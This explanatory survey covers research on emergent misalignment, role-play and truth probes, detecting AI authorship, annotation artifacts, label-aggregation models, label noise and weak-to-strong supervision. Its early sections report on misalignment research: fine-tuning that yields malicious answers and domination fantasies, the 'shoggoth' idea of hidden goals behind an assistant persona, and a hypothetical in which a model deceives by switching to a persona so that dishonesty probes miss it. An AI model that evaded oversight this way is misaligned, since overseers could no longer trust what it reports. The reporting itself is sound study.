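Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this work on four open models. Training on harmful medical, legal or security advice made between 17% and 35% of their answers misaligned. Strengthening a single feature in the largest model, without harmful training, raised the rate to 62%. That feature normally activates when users try to talk an assistant into an "evil" mode. In another model, weakening one feature cut the rate after harmful training to about 1%.

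Only about 20% of the features that the researchers selected made a model misaligned, but random features from the same pool, which had also changed during the harmful training, almost never did. The features that caused misalignment produced different kinds of malice. In Gemma 2, one led to fantasies of world domination and another to rigid rules about how men and women should behave, so "evil" is not a single character in that model.

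Vetter and colleagues next searched a million web documents for those that activated the harmful features most, and found many stories about villains and domination. Models trained on these stories did not reliably become misaligned, but models trained on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The persona selection model can explain the difference, because a story about a villain is evidence about the villain and perhaps the novelist, whereas a villainous answer where the Assistant would speak is evidence about the Assistant. However, the researchers point out that the phrasing of model-written text might also be responsible, and their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

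The Assistant also seems to have precursors in base models. Marks and colleagues describe work on an "Assistant Axis", a direction in the activations with the Assistant near one end, close to helpful professionals. Pushing a model toward the other end makes it act as if it were not an AI assistant. The same direction exists before post-training, when it appears to represent people who resemble the Assistant.

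### Inhuman mistakes and goals outside the persona

Models that can do advanced mathematics have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry". These mistakes don't look human, which seems to count against the view that an assistant is a simulated person. Marks and colleagues reply that a character can't know more than its author, so a novelist who thinks that water boils at 50°C will have even the wisest character repeat the error. Their reply is plausible for counting letters, which language models do badly, but it could be used to explain away almost any strange output unless there is separate evidence that the model lacks the relevant ability.

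Self-contradiction is harder to explain this way. When asked whether 3 + 5 is 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its reasoning that it is, then answered that it isn't, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model had learned two incompatible things about the Assistant: that it is knowledgeable, and that it answers "No" to simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like tricks. They compare the model to an actor with inconsistent stage directions.

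An assistant might also have goals that belong to no persona. In the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional alien monster, the network has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. In the opposite view, the network runs characters as an operating system runs programs, and has no goals of its own. Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate view, in which post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching between personas.

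A model that can switch between simulated speakers could deceive users without simulating a dishonest one. Suppose a model can simulate one person with knowledge up to 2025 and another whose knowledge stops in 2020, and developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could switch to the second person whenever the Olympics come up. That person would be honest in saying they didn't know the answer, so a probe for dishonesty in the speaker might find nothing.

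One experiment suggests that post-training affects more than the Assistant's own replies. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide which of two tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 will receive, and had the model predict how the coin lands. When heads meant an easy probability question and tails meant planning to poison a city's water, the model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, it gave a higher probability to the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model usually gave both outcomes about 50%. A neutral predictor of the user's words would not show this bias. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into how the network simulates other speakers.

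### What a model represents as true while it plays a role

When a model plays Darwin, it denies all knowledge of DNA. The role may change only the model's words, or it may also change its internal representation of what is true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, using 15 historical personas, 10 of them real people and 5 typical figures of a period.

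For each persona, they collected 120 claims that are false today but that the persona would probably have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. They matched these by topic with 120 false claims that the persona would have rejected. Because both sets are false, a probe that responds only to truth should not separate them, but one that responds to the speaker's opinion should.

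The researchers used truth probes trained on statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets, and set the average false statement to 0 and the average true statement to 1. They then measured how far training moved the score:

lift = score after training − score before training

They also inserted false claims into the model's responses and tested whether it defended them when challenged and whether it relied on them in later reasoning. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

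| Training | False claims used to measure lift | Lift | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 question-and-answer examples in character | Believed by the persona | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | Believed by the persona | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful medical advice (emergent misalignment) | Denial or praise of historical atrocities | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

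After ordinary persona training, the models identified themselves as the historical person 98% of the time, but they defended few of that person's false beliefs and often withdrew a claim while staying in character. Open Character Training goes further by training a model to prefer replies that fit a written description of the character's outlook, then training it on the character's descriptions of itself. Models trained this way also denied modern facts more often than before.

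The truth probe mostly did not follow the persona's opinion, though the opinion had some effect on its scores. After ordinary persona training, the claims that the persona believed scored higher relative to the matched claims than they had before, for all 15 personas. But the believed claims still averaged only 0.43 on the truth scale, compared with 0.86 for claims that were accepted then and are true now.

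The comparison with emergent misalignment is less direct, because the increase there comes from different claims. Praise for the perpetrators of an atrocity is partly a value judgement, and a probe trained on plain facts may respond to the approval in such a statement. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn that the probes may track coherence or likelihood. But the amount of training doesn't explain the gap, since character training with the same number of examples had a smaller effect. A smaller model trained on insecure code showed the same pattern as the models trained on medical advice.

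The researchers propose that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's worldview. The direction that best separates true from false statements had a cosine similarity with the original direction of about 0.97 after persona training and about 0.58 after emergent misalignment, where 1 means identical. Both results can fit the persona selection model, since a persona such as Darwin may be a part that the Assistant plays, whereas training on harmful advice may change the Assistant itself.

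Sturgeon and colleagues also found an endorsement direction, which separates the claims a persona would believe from those it would reject. Its cosine similarity with the truth direction was −0.003, so the two are almost perpendicular. This suggests that the model encodes whether a claim is true separately from whether the speaker would endorse it. The near-zero similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The endorsement direction may also just pick out the false claims that sound old-fashioned.

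A predictor would still benefit from encoding what a speaker believes separately from what is true. To continue a historical novel, it helps to know both what a character thinks and what will happen when they act on it. So a model can lack a single set of beliefs of its own, as Andreas argues, and still keep a fairly stable record of which claims are true, or at least of which ones modern authors accept.

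### Recognising a human or an AI author

Whether a person or an AI wrote a text is another fact about its author. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested whether models encode this fact and whether they report it. The study used six families of open models and three sets of German texts: chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries. The chat messages and newspaper passages were probably not in the models' training data, since the messages were unpublished and the articles were apparently not available in digital form.

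Success can be measured by how often a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human one, where chance is 50%. Laubrock's results for probes correspond to about 83% for the chat messages, 97% for the newspaper passages and over 99% for the textbook summaries. The models' own answers, measured by the probabilities they gave to "AI" and "human", scored much lower. After post-training, Qwen3 8B scored about 24% on the newspaper passages, which means it usually gave the human text the higher "AI" score.

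A general reluctance to answer "AI" can't explain a score below 50%, because it would lower every text's score equally. On the chat messages, most post-trained models treated long words and nouns as signs of an AI author, although the AI messages in that set used more verbs. Post-training lowered performance in 14 of 18 comparisons between a base model and its final version. On another task, it improved what models report. Several base models answered badly when asked whether negated statements were true, although probes could read the truth from their activations almost perfectly, and post-training corrected their answers.

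The probes may have detected habits of wording rather than authorship. Classifiers that only counted words did as well as the probes or better, and a probe trained on newspaper passages tended to label human chat messages as AI-written and AI messages as human. Laubrock then added about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to one model's training. Its answers improved on the newspaper passages and textbook summaries but became worse than chance on the chat messages. The model had learned which features indicate AI writing in news, and some of those features indicate a human author in a chat.

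*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026) found much better self-recognition with a narrower question. When asked whether it had written a one-sentence news summary, Llama 3.1 70B answered yes with a probability of 85% to 88% for its own summaries and almost never for human ones. But it also answered yes for summaries by its base model. Its answers depended on how much the text sounded like the Assistant. When it had written the summaries in character, it answered yes for 89% of those it had written as a librarian and only 5% of those it had written as a pirate.

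G. also asked the question while the model was playing a character. For characters with a distinctive style, such as the pirate, the best predictor of the answer was how much more uncertain the model was about the text's words when playing the Assistant than when playing that character. He interprets this as a rough Bayesian comparison between two possible authors, the character and the Assistant. The evidence is correlational, however, and he did not identify the internal mechanism. Laubrock's models had no familiar voice to compare the AI texts with, because other models had written them, often to imitate a particular person's style.

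## Annotators' habits in crowd-written datasets

Much training data comes from people whom researchers pay to write sentences or label examples. These annotators find quick ways to do the job, and their habits leave patterns in the data. A model can then score well by learning the habits instead of the skill the researchers intended.

### Answers without the question

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. To build the SNLI dataset, researchers showed annotators a photo caption and asked for three new sentences: one definitely true given the caption (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the guidelines gave these examples:

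- **Entailment:** "There are animals outdoors."
- **Neutral:** "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- **Contradiction:** "The pets are sitting on a couch."

MultiNLI, a later dataset of over 400,000 pairs, used the same procedure with premises from many kinds of speech and writing.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses without their premises. It chose the right label 67.0% of the time on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% of the time on MultiNLI's two test sets. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%. Because the correct label depends on whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, the classifier must have learned patterns in how annotators write, which the researchers called annotation artifacts.

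Annotators knew the label before they wrote the sentence, so any habit they had when writing contradictions became evidence of a contradiction. They could quickly contradict a caption by denying it or by saying that everyone in it was asleep. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) examined about a third of SNLI's training data, where 93% of the hypotheses with the word "Nobody" and 84% of those with "sleeping" were contradictions. For neutral sentences, annotators often added a detail or a reason, with words such as "tall" or "because". For entailed sentences, they chose more general words, such as "animal" for a dog. The example in the guidelines uses both "animals" and "outdoors", which probably gave annotators the idea of using general words.

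Gururangan and colleagues also tested three leading models of the time, which read both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the simple classifier got right and 72.7% on the others. The researchers concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts, but part of the gap may exist because some examples with artifacts are also easier. Annotators often replaced "dog" with "animal", for instance, which is an easy inference.

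Deleting the easy examples can create new artifacts. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word only in the other two classes, so a model can learn that "no" rules out a contradiction.

### Recognising the annotator

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested whether models also learn the habits of individual annotators. They trained BERT, an early language model, on MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, with and without an identifier for the annotator who wrote each example.

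| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Accuracy without identifier | Accuracy with identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. Knowing who wrote a question does not help someone who answers it from knowledge of the subject.

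BERT could also recognise productive annotators from their sentences. Its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top five annotators of CommonsenseQA. It scored 0.8 for one person who had written 24% of OpenBookQA, but below 0.5 for the top annotators of MultiNLI.

The researchers then tested BERT on examples from annotators whose work was not in its training data. On OpenBookQA, all five groups of annotators they tried gave accuracy 12 to 23 percentage points lower than a random split of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for about half of the groups, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MultiNLI.

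Geva and colleagues checked whether some annotators simply write harder questions. They moved between 10% and 30% of one annotator's examples into the training data and tested on the rest. If the questions were only harder, training on a few of them should make little difference. Instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the model had been unfamiliar with that person's way of writing. Accuracy hardly changed on MultiNLI, perhaps because it has far more examples and they are spread more evenly across annotators.

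### What later datasets and models changed

Researchers responded by building datasets with fewer artifacts. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) describes two. For ANLI, annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled a strong model, and other people checked the labels. HANS consists of sentences generated from templates so that shortcuts such as counting shared words fail.

Models have changed even more. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on sentences with all the nouns removed. They measured how much of its above-chance performance a model keeps:

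R = 100 × (s_altered − c) / (s_complete − c)

Here s is the score on altered or complete sentences, and c is the score from guessing. A model that scores 90% on complete sentences and 70% without nouns, where guessing gives 33%, keeps about 65% of its margin over guessing. The seven models that answered without first reasoning in writing kept 36% to 70% on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI.

MultiNLI might have been in the models' training data, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built new examples from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some hypotheses followed MultiNLI's instructions and examples, and others avoided its best-known cues. All eight models scored between 93% and 98% on complete sentences without those cues, so the models don't need the cues to draw the inference.

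Models can also still exploit the cues. When the researchers removed nouns, every model kept more of its performance on the MultiNLI-style examples (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When they left only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "no" and "never", the order reversed for all seven models. The two kinds of hypothesis also differ in length, but that alone would not easily explain the reversal. The experiment does not show how much the models rely on cues when given the whole sentence.

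Replacing the annotators with language models makes the artifacts stronger. Proebsting and Poliak gave three models the instructions that SNLI's annotators had received. Classifiers that saw only the hypotheses scored 86% to 96% on the models' hypotheses, compared with 72% on the human-written ones. GPT-4's hypotheses contained the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. A classifier trained on human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, which was higher than its score on new human-written ones. So GPT-4 shares many of the annotators' habits and follows them more regularly.

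### Three reporters instead of one

One reporter's yes-or-no posts are not enough to determine how often it rains in Leeds, because a careless reporter would post the same things as a perfect reporter in a wetter city. Posts from several reporters can be enough, because the pattern of their agreement also carries information.

Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, for medical records in which the patient's true response is unknown. Their model assumes that each item i has one true class k, which occurs with probability π_k. Each annotator m has a table of probabilities θ_m(j | k), the chance of answering j when the truth is k. Given the truth, the annotators' errors are independent, so the probability of all their answers z_im to one item is

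P(answers to item i) = Σ_k π_k · Π_m θ_m(z_im | k)

The product runs over annotators and the sum over possible truths.

Suppose three people in Leeds independently post whether it rained. Under the first account, it rains on 30% of days, and each reporter posts "rain" on 90% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. All three then post "rain" on 0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.7 × 0.2³ = 22.4% of days. If the reporters are perfect and it rains on 41% of days, all three post "rain" on 41% of days. The table also includes the two other accounts that a single reporter's posts could not rule out.

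| Account | All three say rain | Two do | One does | None do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain on 30% of days, careless reporters | 22.4% | 14.0% | 27.7% | 35.9% |
| Rain on 41% of days, perfect reporters | 41.0% | 0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Rain on 50% of days, reporters miss 18% of it | 27.6% | 18.2% | 4.0% | 50.3% |
| Reporters post "rain" at random on 41% of days | 6.9% | 29.8% | 42.8% | 20.5% |

Each reporter posts "rain" on 41% of days in every row, but the patterns of agreement between reporters differ from row to row, so enough days of posts would show which account is right.

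In practice nobody has a list of candidate accounts, and one has to estimate π and θ from the answers. Dawid and Skene used the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets them out. The E-step treats the current estimates as correct and calculates the probability q_i(k) that item i belongs to class k:

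q_i(k) ∝ π_k · Π_m θ_m(z_im | k)

The M-step treats these probabilities as fractional counts and re-estimates everything else from the N items:

π_k = (1/N) Σ_i q_i(k)

θ_m(j | k) = [sum of q_i(k) over items where m answered j] / [sum of q_i(k) over all items]

If two of the three reporters post "rain" one day and the current estimates match the first account, the weight for rain is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0243, and the weight for a dry day is 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0224. The probability of rain is 0.0243 / (0.0243 + 0.0224), or 52%. A majority vote would count the day as wet, whereas the M-step counts it as 0.52 of a wet day. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

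Even with three reporters, one ambiguity remains. Suppose it rains on 70% of days, and the reporters post "rain" on only 20% of wet days and 90% of dry ones. This is the first row of the table with wet and dry exchanged, and it gives the same frequencies. Excluding it requires assuming that reporters are right more often than wrong. The version of the algorithm in *SkillAggregation* (2024) favours solutions that fit this assumption by starting every accuracy at a random value between 0.5 and 1. EM can also stop at estimates that are not the best ones, and *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that the quality of its solution is hard to characterise in general.

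If the reporters copy one another, the advantage of having three disappears. Suppose the first is careless in the usual way and the other two repeat the first one's post. Their posts then always agree, as perfect reporters' would, and all three post "rain" on 41% of days. The Dawid-Skene model assumes independent errors, so it would attribute this agreement to perfect accuracy. It would assign rain a probability of 100% whenever they posted it, although the true probability is only 66%.

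Annotators can share habits without talking to each other. Proebsting and Poliak cite an estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers hired for a summarising task probably used a language model. Workers who rely on the same model will tend to repeat its errors.

Errors can also coincide because some items are hard for everyone. An extension called GLAD gives annotator m an ability α_m and item i an easiness β_i:

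P(m labels item i correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_m β_i))

An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, and 50% of the time on an item with an easiness of 0. The model can therefore account for several annotators guessing on the same blurry photograph, but it still assumes that the photograph has one correct label.

### When there may be no single right answer

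Many NLI examples seem to lack a single correct label. The ChaosNLI dataset contains 100 labels for each of about 3,000 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI. For the premise "Sorry but that's how it is" and the hypothesis "This is how things are and there are no apologies about it," 48 annotators chose entailment, 40 contradiction and 12 neutral, presumably because they disagreed on whether "sorry" is an apology. Madaan and colleagues report that the majority answer differs from the original label for 32% of the MultiNLI pairs and 25% of the SNLI pairs, though the pairs in ChaosNLI are harder than the average pair in either dataset.

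Part of the disagreement comes from the instructions. A sentence about two women in the wilderness conflicts with one about two women in a living room only if both describe the same women at the same time. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found such uncertainty in nearly half of the ChaosNLI examples it examined. Clearer instructions could remove this kind of disagreement, but people would still read some sentences differently.

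Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) offer a way to separate the sources of disagreement in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. They borrow from survey research and psychological testing, where an answer is a true value plus error. For annotator i, item j and occasion t, they write

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the item's true label, β_j is error due to the item's difficulty, ρ_i is the annotator's lasting tendency, such as strictness or lack of expertise, and σ_ijt is error due to the occasion, such as tiredness. Since labels are categories, the sum determines the probability of a correct label rather than the label itself. If people can reasonably differ, each annotator gets a truth of their own:

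μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

where δ_ij is the lasting difference between how this annotator and people in general interpret the item.

Labels alone don't show whether an unusual answer reflects ρ or δ, so Chew and colleagues used VariErr, a dataset in which four annotators labelled 500 NLI pairs and explained each label in writing. Two months later, the annotators judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. The researchers fitted three statistical models to estimate how much each source contributed to the variation. The table gives these estimates as standard deviations on the log-odds scale.

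| Source of variation | Label differs from consensus | Annotator later rejects own label | Judge accepts a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Annotator who gave the label | 0.30 | 1.19 | 0.13 |
| Annotator who judged it | – | – | 1.08 |
| Particular pair of the two | – | – | 0.48 |

Labels on ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of differing from the consensus, but lower odds of later being rejected by the annotators who gave them. Annotators thus tended to keep to their own readings even when others did not share them. Chew and colleagues conclude that assuming a separate truth for each person suits the task better than assuming one shared truth.

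The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. The last column doesn't meet the researchers' criterion for personal truths, which was that variation between labellers and between particular pairs should far exceed variation between items. The variation between judges is large, but some judges may simply be stricter than others. The pairs also include annotators judging their own labels, which they may accept more readily than other people's. The researchers point out that two annotators can agree consistently because they share a shortcut.

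If the truth varies between people, a majority vote discards valid answers. One alternative is to train on all the votes. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) found that image classifiers trained this way predicted the distribution of people's labels better than classifiers trained on the majority label. Another is to predict each person's label. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) did this by having the model learn a vector for each annotator. The accuracy of one version of the model rose from 63% to 70% on a dataset of emotions in text. Both methods also learn from careless answers, because they don't separate a person's view from their mistakes.

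### Separating group views from noise

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) designed *NUTMEG* to keep disagreements between groups while removing noise. The user first assigns each annotator to a group, for instance by age or education. The model assumes that item i has one true label T_ik for each group k, and that annotator j has a competence θ_j between 0 and 1. On each item, the annotator gives their group's true label with probability θ_j, and otherwise draws an answer from a personal distribution ξ_j:

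P(j answers a) = θ_j · [1 if a = T_ik, else 0] + (1 − θ_j) · ξ_j(a)

An annotator with a competence of 0.8 who otherwise picks evenly between two labels gives their group's label 90% of the time. The model estimates the groups' labels and each annotator's competence together. It estimates a lower competence for someone who often disagrees with their own group, and a different label for a group that as a whole disagrees with the others.

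The researchers tested NUTMEG on artificial data with 150 annotators, 20% of them in a minority group, and five labels for each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed on more items, older methods still found the majority's true labels but increasingly missed the minority's. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' true labels. Its estimates of annotators' competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar method that assumes one truth for everyone and tends to mistake members of the minority for careless workers. However, the artificial data followed NUTMEG's assumptions, which favours it.

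Capturing a minority's views accurately takes more labels per item when the minority is smaller. Five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the minority's views when it made up 30% of annotators, but even 15 were too few when it made up only 10%.

Results on real ratings were less consistent. The researchers trained classifiers on labels from NUTMEG and other methods, then compared the classifiers' predictions with each demographic group's ratings of new texts. NUTMEG's labels gave the best predictions for politeness. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly, which the researchers attribute to a lack of systematic differences between the groups. People of the same age or education can also disagree about what is offensive, and NUTMEG treats this disagreement as noise.

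NUTMEG can't distinguish a group's considered view from a mistake that most of the group shares. Suppose most annotators in one group rate "bless your heart" as polite because they have never met its sarcastic use. Their ratings look the same as those of a group that knows the sarcastic use and still finds the phrase polite. Written explanations like those in VariErr might separate the two cases. Explaining the sarcastic use to the first group and asking them to rate the phrase again might also work.

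## Which label errors a stronger student learns

Three annotators who each label 70% of items correctly can do better together than any one of them alone. If they make their errors independently, a majority vote is right whenever at least two of them are right:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

If eleven annotators are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right about 92% of the time. But if they all err on the same items, the majority's accuracy stays at 70% no matter how many people vote.

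Real annotators fall in between. Suppose they all mislabel the same 20% of items and also make independent errors on 12.5% of the rest. Each is again right 70% of the time, but a majority vote of three is now right only about 77% of the time, and adding more annotators can't raise that above 80%. The shared errors are systematic because something about the item predicts them, such as its length or an unfamiliar word, while the independent errors are random and can't be predicted from the item.

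The Dawid-Skene method tries to remove label errors before training. A model can also remove some errors itself, even if each item has only one label, because it learns from many similar items. Suppose 30% of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random. The best predictor of the labels then gives the correct answer a probability of 70% on every item, so its more probable answer is always right. If the wrong labels are instead those of the longest 30% of texts, the best predictor gives the wrong answer for all of those texts.

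### Image classifiers and random labels

In an early demonstration with image classification, *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added up to 100 randomly labelled images to the training data for every correctly labelled one. With 100 added per correct label on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with the 10.1 expected if all were random. The best network still classified 91% of new digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for each correct one.

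The random labels pull the network in different directions and roughly cancel out, but the remaining signal is weak, so the network needs more data. It needed 2,000 correctly labelled digits to reach 90% accuracy when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were fifty.

Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong labels more common than others. Accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one. The errors in these experiments depended at most on an image's class, so the experiments did not cover errors that depend on the image itself. For example, people are more likely to mislabel a badly written 7 than a clear one.

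Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that when all wrong labels are equally likely, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy with enough data, as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. For ten classes the limit is 90%, the point at which the correct label stops being the most common one.

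### Chess models that outplay their sources

A model that imitates people can also play chess better than any of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three models on games from Lichess, which also supplied Karvonen's data. The first model learned only from players rated up to 1000, the second from players up to 1300 and the third from players up to 1500. The first two reached ratings of around 1500 in games against Stockfish, but the third did not surpass the players it imitated.

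The improvement appeared only when the researchers lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how a model chooses among moves. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move with the probability it predicts. Near 0, it almost always plays the most probable move. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, and the rest spread evenly over six bad moves. A model that imitates them finds the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1 and nearly always at 0.001. But if 40% find the best move and half make the same bad move, the model nearly always makes that bad move at 0.001.

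Zhang and colleagues proved that low temperature is necessary in a simplified setting. Suppose k players f₁ to f_k each contribute an equal share of the moves in every position. A model that fits these moves perfectly learns the average of the players' probabilities, so its average reward R is also the average of theirs:

R(model) = (1/k) Σ_i R(f_i) ≤ max_i R(f_i)

At a temperature of 1, the model therefore can't beat the best player. At a sufficiently low temperature, it beats every player if and only if always choosing the most common move would. This condition holds for a single player who knows the best move but sometimes plays at random. It also holds for several players who each play perfectly in their own kind of position and randomly elsewhere, provided the test includes more than one kind.

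The theorem assumes unlimited data and players who all face the same positions. In real games, most positions after about move 15 occur only once in the data, so the model must combine what different players did in similar positions. Karvonen's probes also suggest that such models estimate a player's strength. If so, the most probable move is the one most common among players at that level, rather than among all players.

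Lowering the temperature of the model capped at 1000 raised its chance of playing Stockfish's preferred move from 22.6% to 29.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points on average. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, as one would expect if weak players play reasonably until they make a serious mistake, and different players make different mistakes.

The researchers suspect that the model capped at 1500 failed because the moves in its training data were less varied. In common positions, moves varied less in the datasets with higher caps. Players rated 1000 may play like 1500 players who make more random errors, but random errors alone don't explain the difference between 1500 and 2000 players. If most players at 1500 miss the same tactic, the most common move at that level won't be the right one.

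Voting is only one way for a model to surpass its sources. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call it skill denoising and add two others:

- **Skill selection:** the model follows whichever people know most about a topic, because they write most of the text about it.
- **Skill generalization:** the model combines facts that no single person knows. If one person knows the town where someone was born and another knows which country the town is in, the model may be able to name the country of birth.

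They tested skill denoising with invented facts and 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on the experts' texts answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but only about 20% at temperature 1. On a typical fact, 80 of the 100 experts were wrong, but they gave many different wrong answers, so the correct answer was still usually the most common.

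Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so voting can fail. Skill selection can still work if people write mainly about what they know. For two experts a and b, the researchers prove that a model can surpass both only if

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

Here r_a(x) is the reward that expert a's answer earns on question x, and g(a | x) is the probability that a text about x comes from expert a. The condition is that the better-informed expert tends to write more about each question. A myth about contract law may be widespread, but if lawyers write most of the text about contracts, the most common answer in that text can still be correct.

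### A weak teacher for a strong model

A model that has already learned a lot from other text might need labels only to identify which task to perform. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small language model, the teacher, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels. They also trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, and used its performance as a ceiling for the student's.

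The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far the student gets from the teacher's accuracy to the ceiling:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 0.5. It would be 0 if the student only matched its teacher. The largest student was GPT-4.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
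| 22 language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, sometimes over 40% with a teacher closer in size | A chain of models, each teaching a larger one |
| Preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the conversations without the preferences |

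The confidence reward helped most on the language datasets. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. In later experiments by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, a similar reward was the only method that showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

The weak results on preferences matter because developers use this task to train reward models, which score an assistant's answers and so guide its further training. Burns and colleagues do not establish why the student did so much worse here than on the language datasets. The "correct" labels in this task were people's own choices, so even a PGR of 100% would show only that the student predicted those choices as well as the ceiling model did, not that people had chosen the better answers.

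In 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported that a team of Claude agents reached a much higher PGR, 0.97, on a dataset of chat preferences. Two human researchers had first spent seven days testing existing methods on small Qwen models and reached 0.23, and the agents then worked for five more days. But according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results disappeared in production, so the agents may have found methods that suit one dataset but don't generalize.

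Students might also do well because their original training text contained similar questions and answers. Burns and colleagues tested this with image models pretrained without class labels. A teacher with 56.6% accuracy produced a student with 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of about 42%. Earlier exposure to labels therefore can't be the whole explanation.

### Equally accurate labels with different errors

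Burns and colleagues also varied the teacher's errors while keeping its accuracy the same. Their teachers and students were linear classifiers trained on a language model's activations on science questions. Each teacher used only some of the numbers in the activations. The student used all of them, so it could reproduce any teacher exactly. The student barely improved on its teacher, and it agreed with the teacher's labels more often than those labels were correct.

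The researchers then flipped some of the correct labels at random until the set was only as accurate as the teacher's labels. A student trained on this set was far more accurate than the labels. Finally, they added random flips to the labels of a teacher that used 300 of the numbers. A student trained on those labels was about as accurate as the teacher had been without the flips. It had learned the teacher's systematic errors but not the random ones, as students generally do when they can represent their teacher's mistakes.

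Another experiment made imitation as easy as possible by adding the teacher's answer to every prompt. The prompt presented the answer as a person's opinion, then asked for the model's own. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence reward, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with it. The student could have ignored the opinion and answered the question, but the opinion predicted the training labels perfectly.

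### Gaining by disagreement

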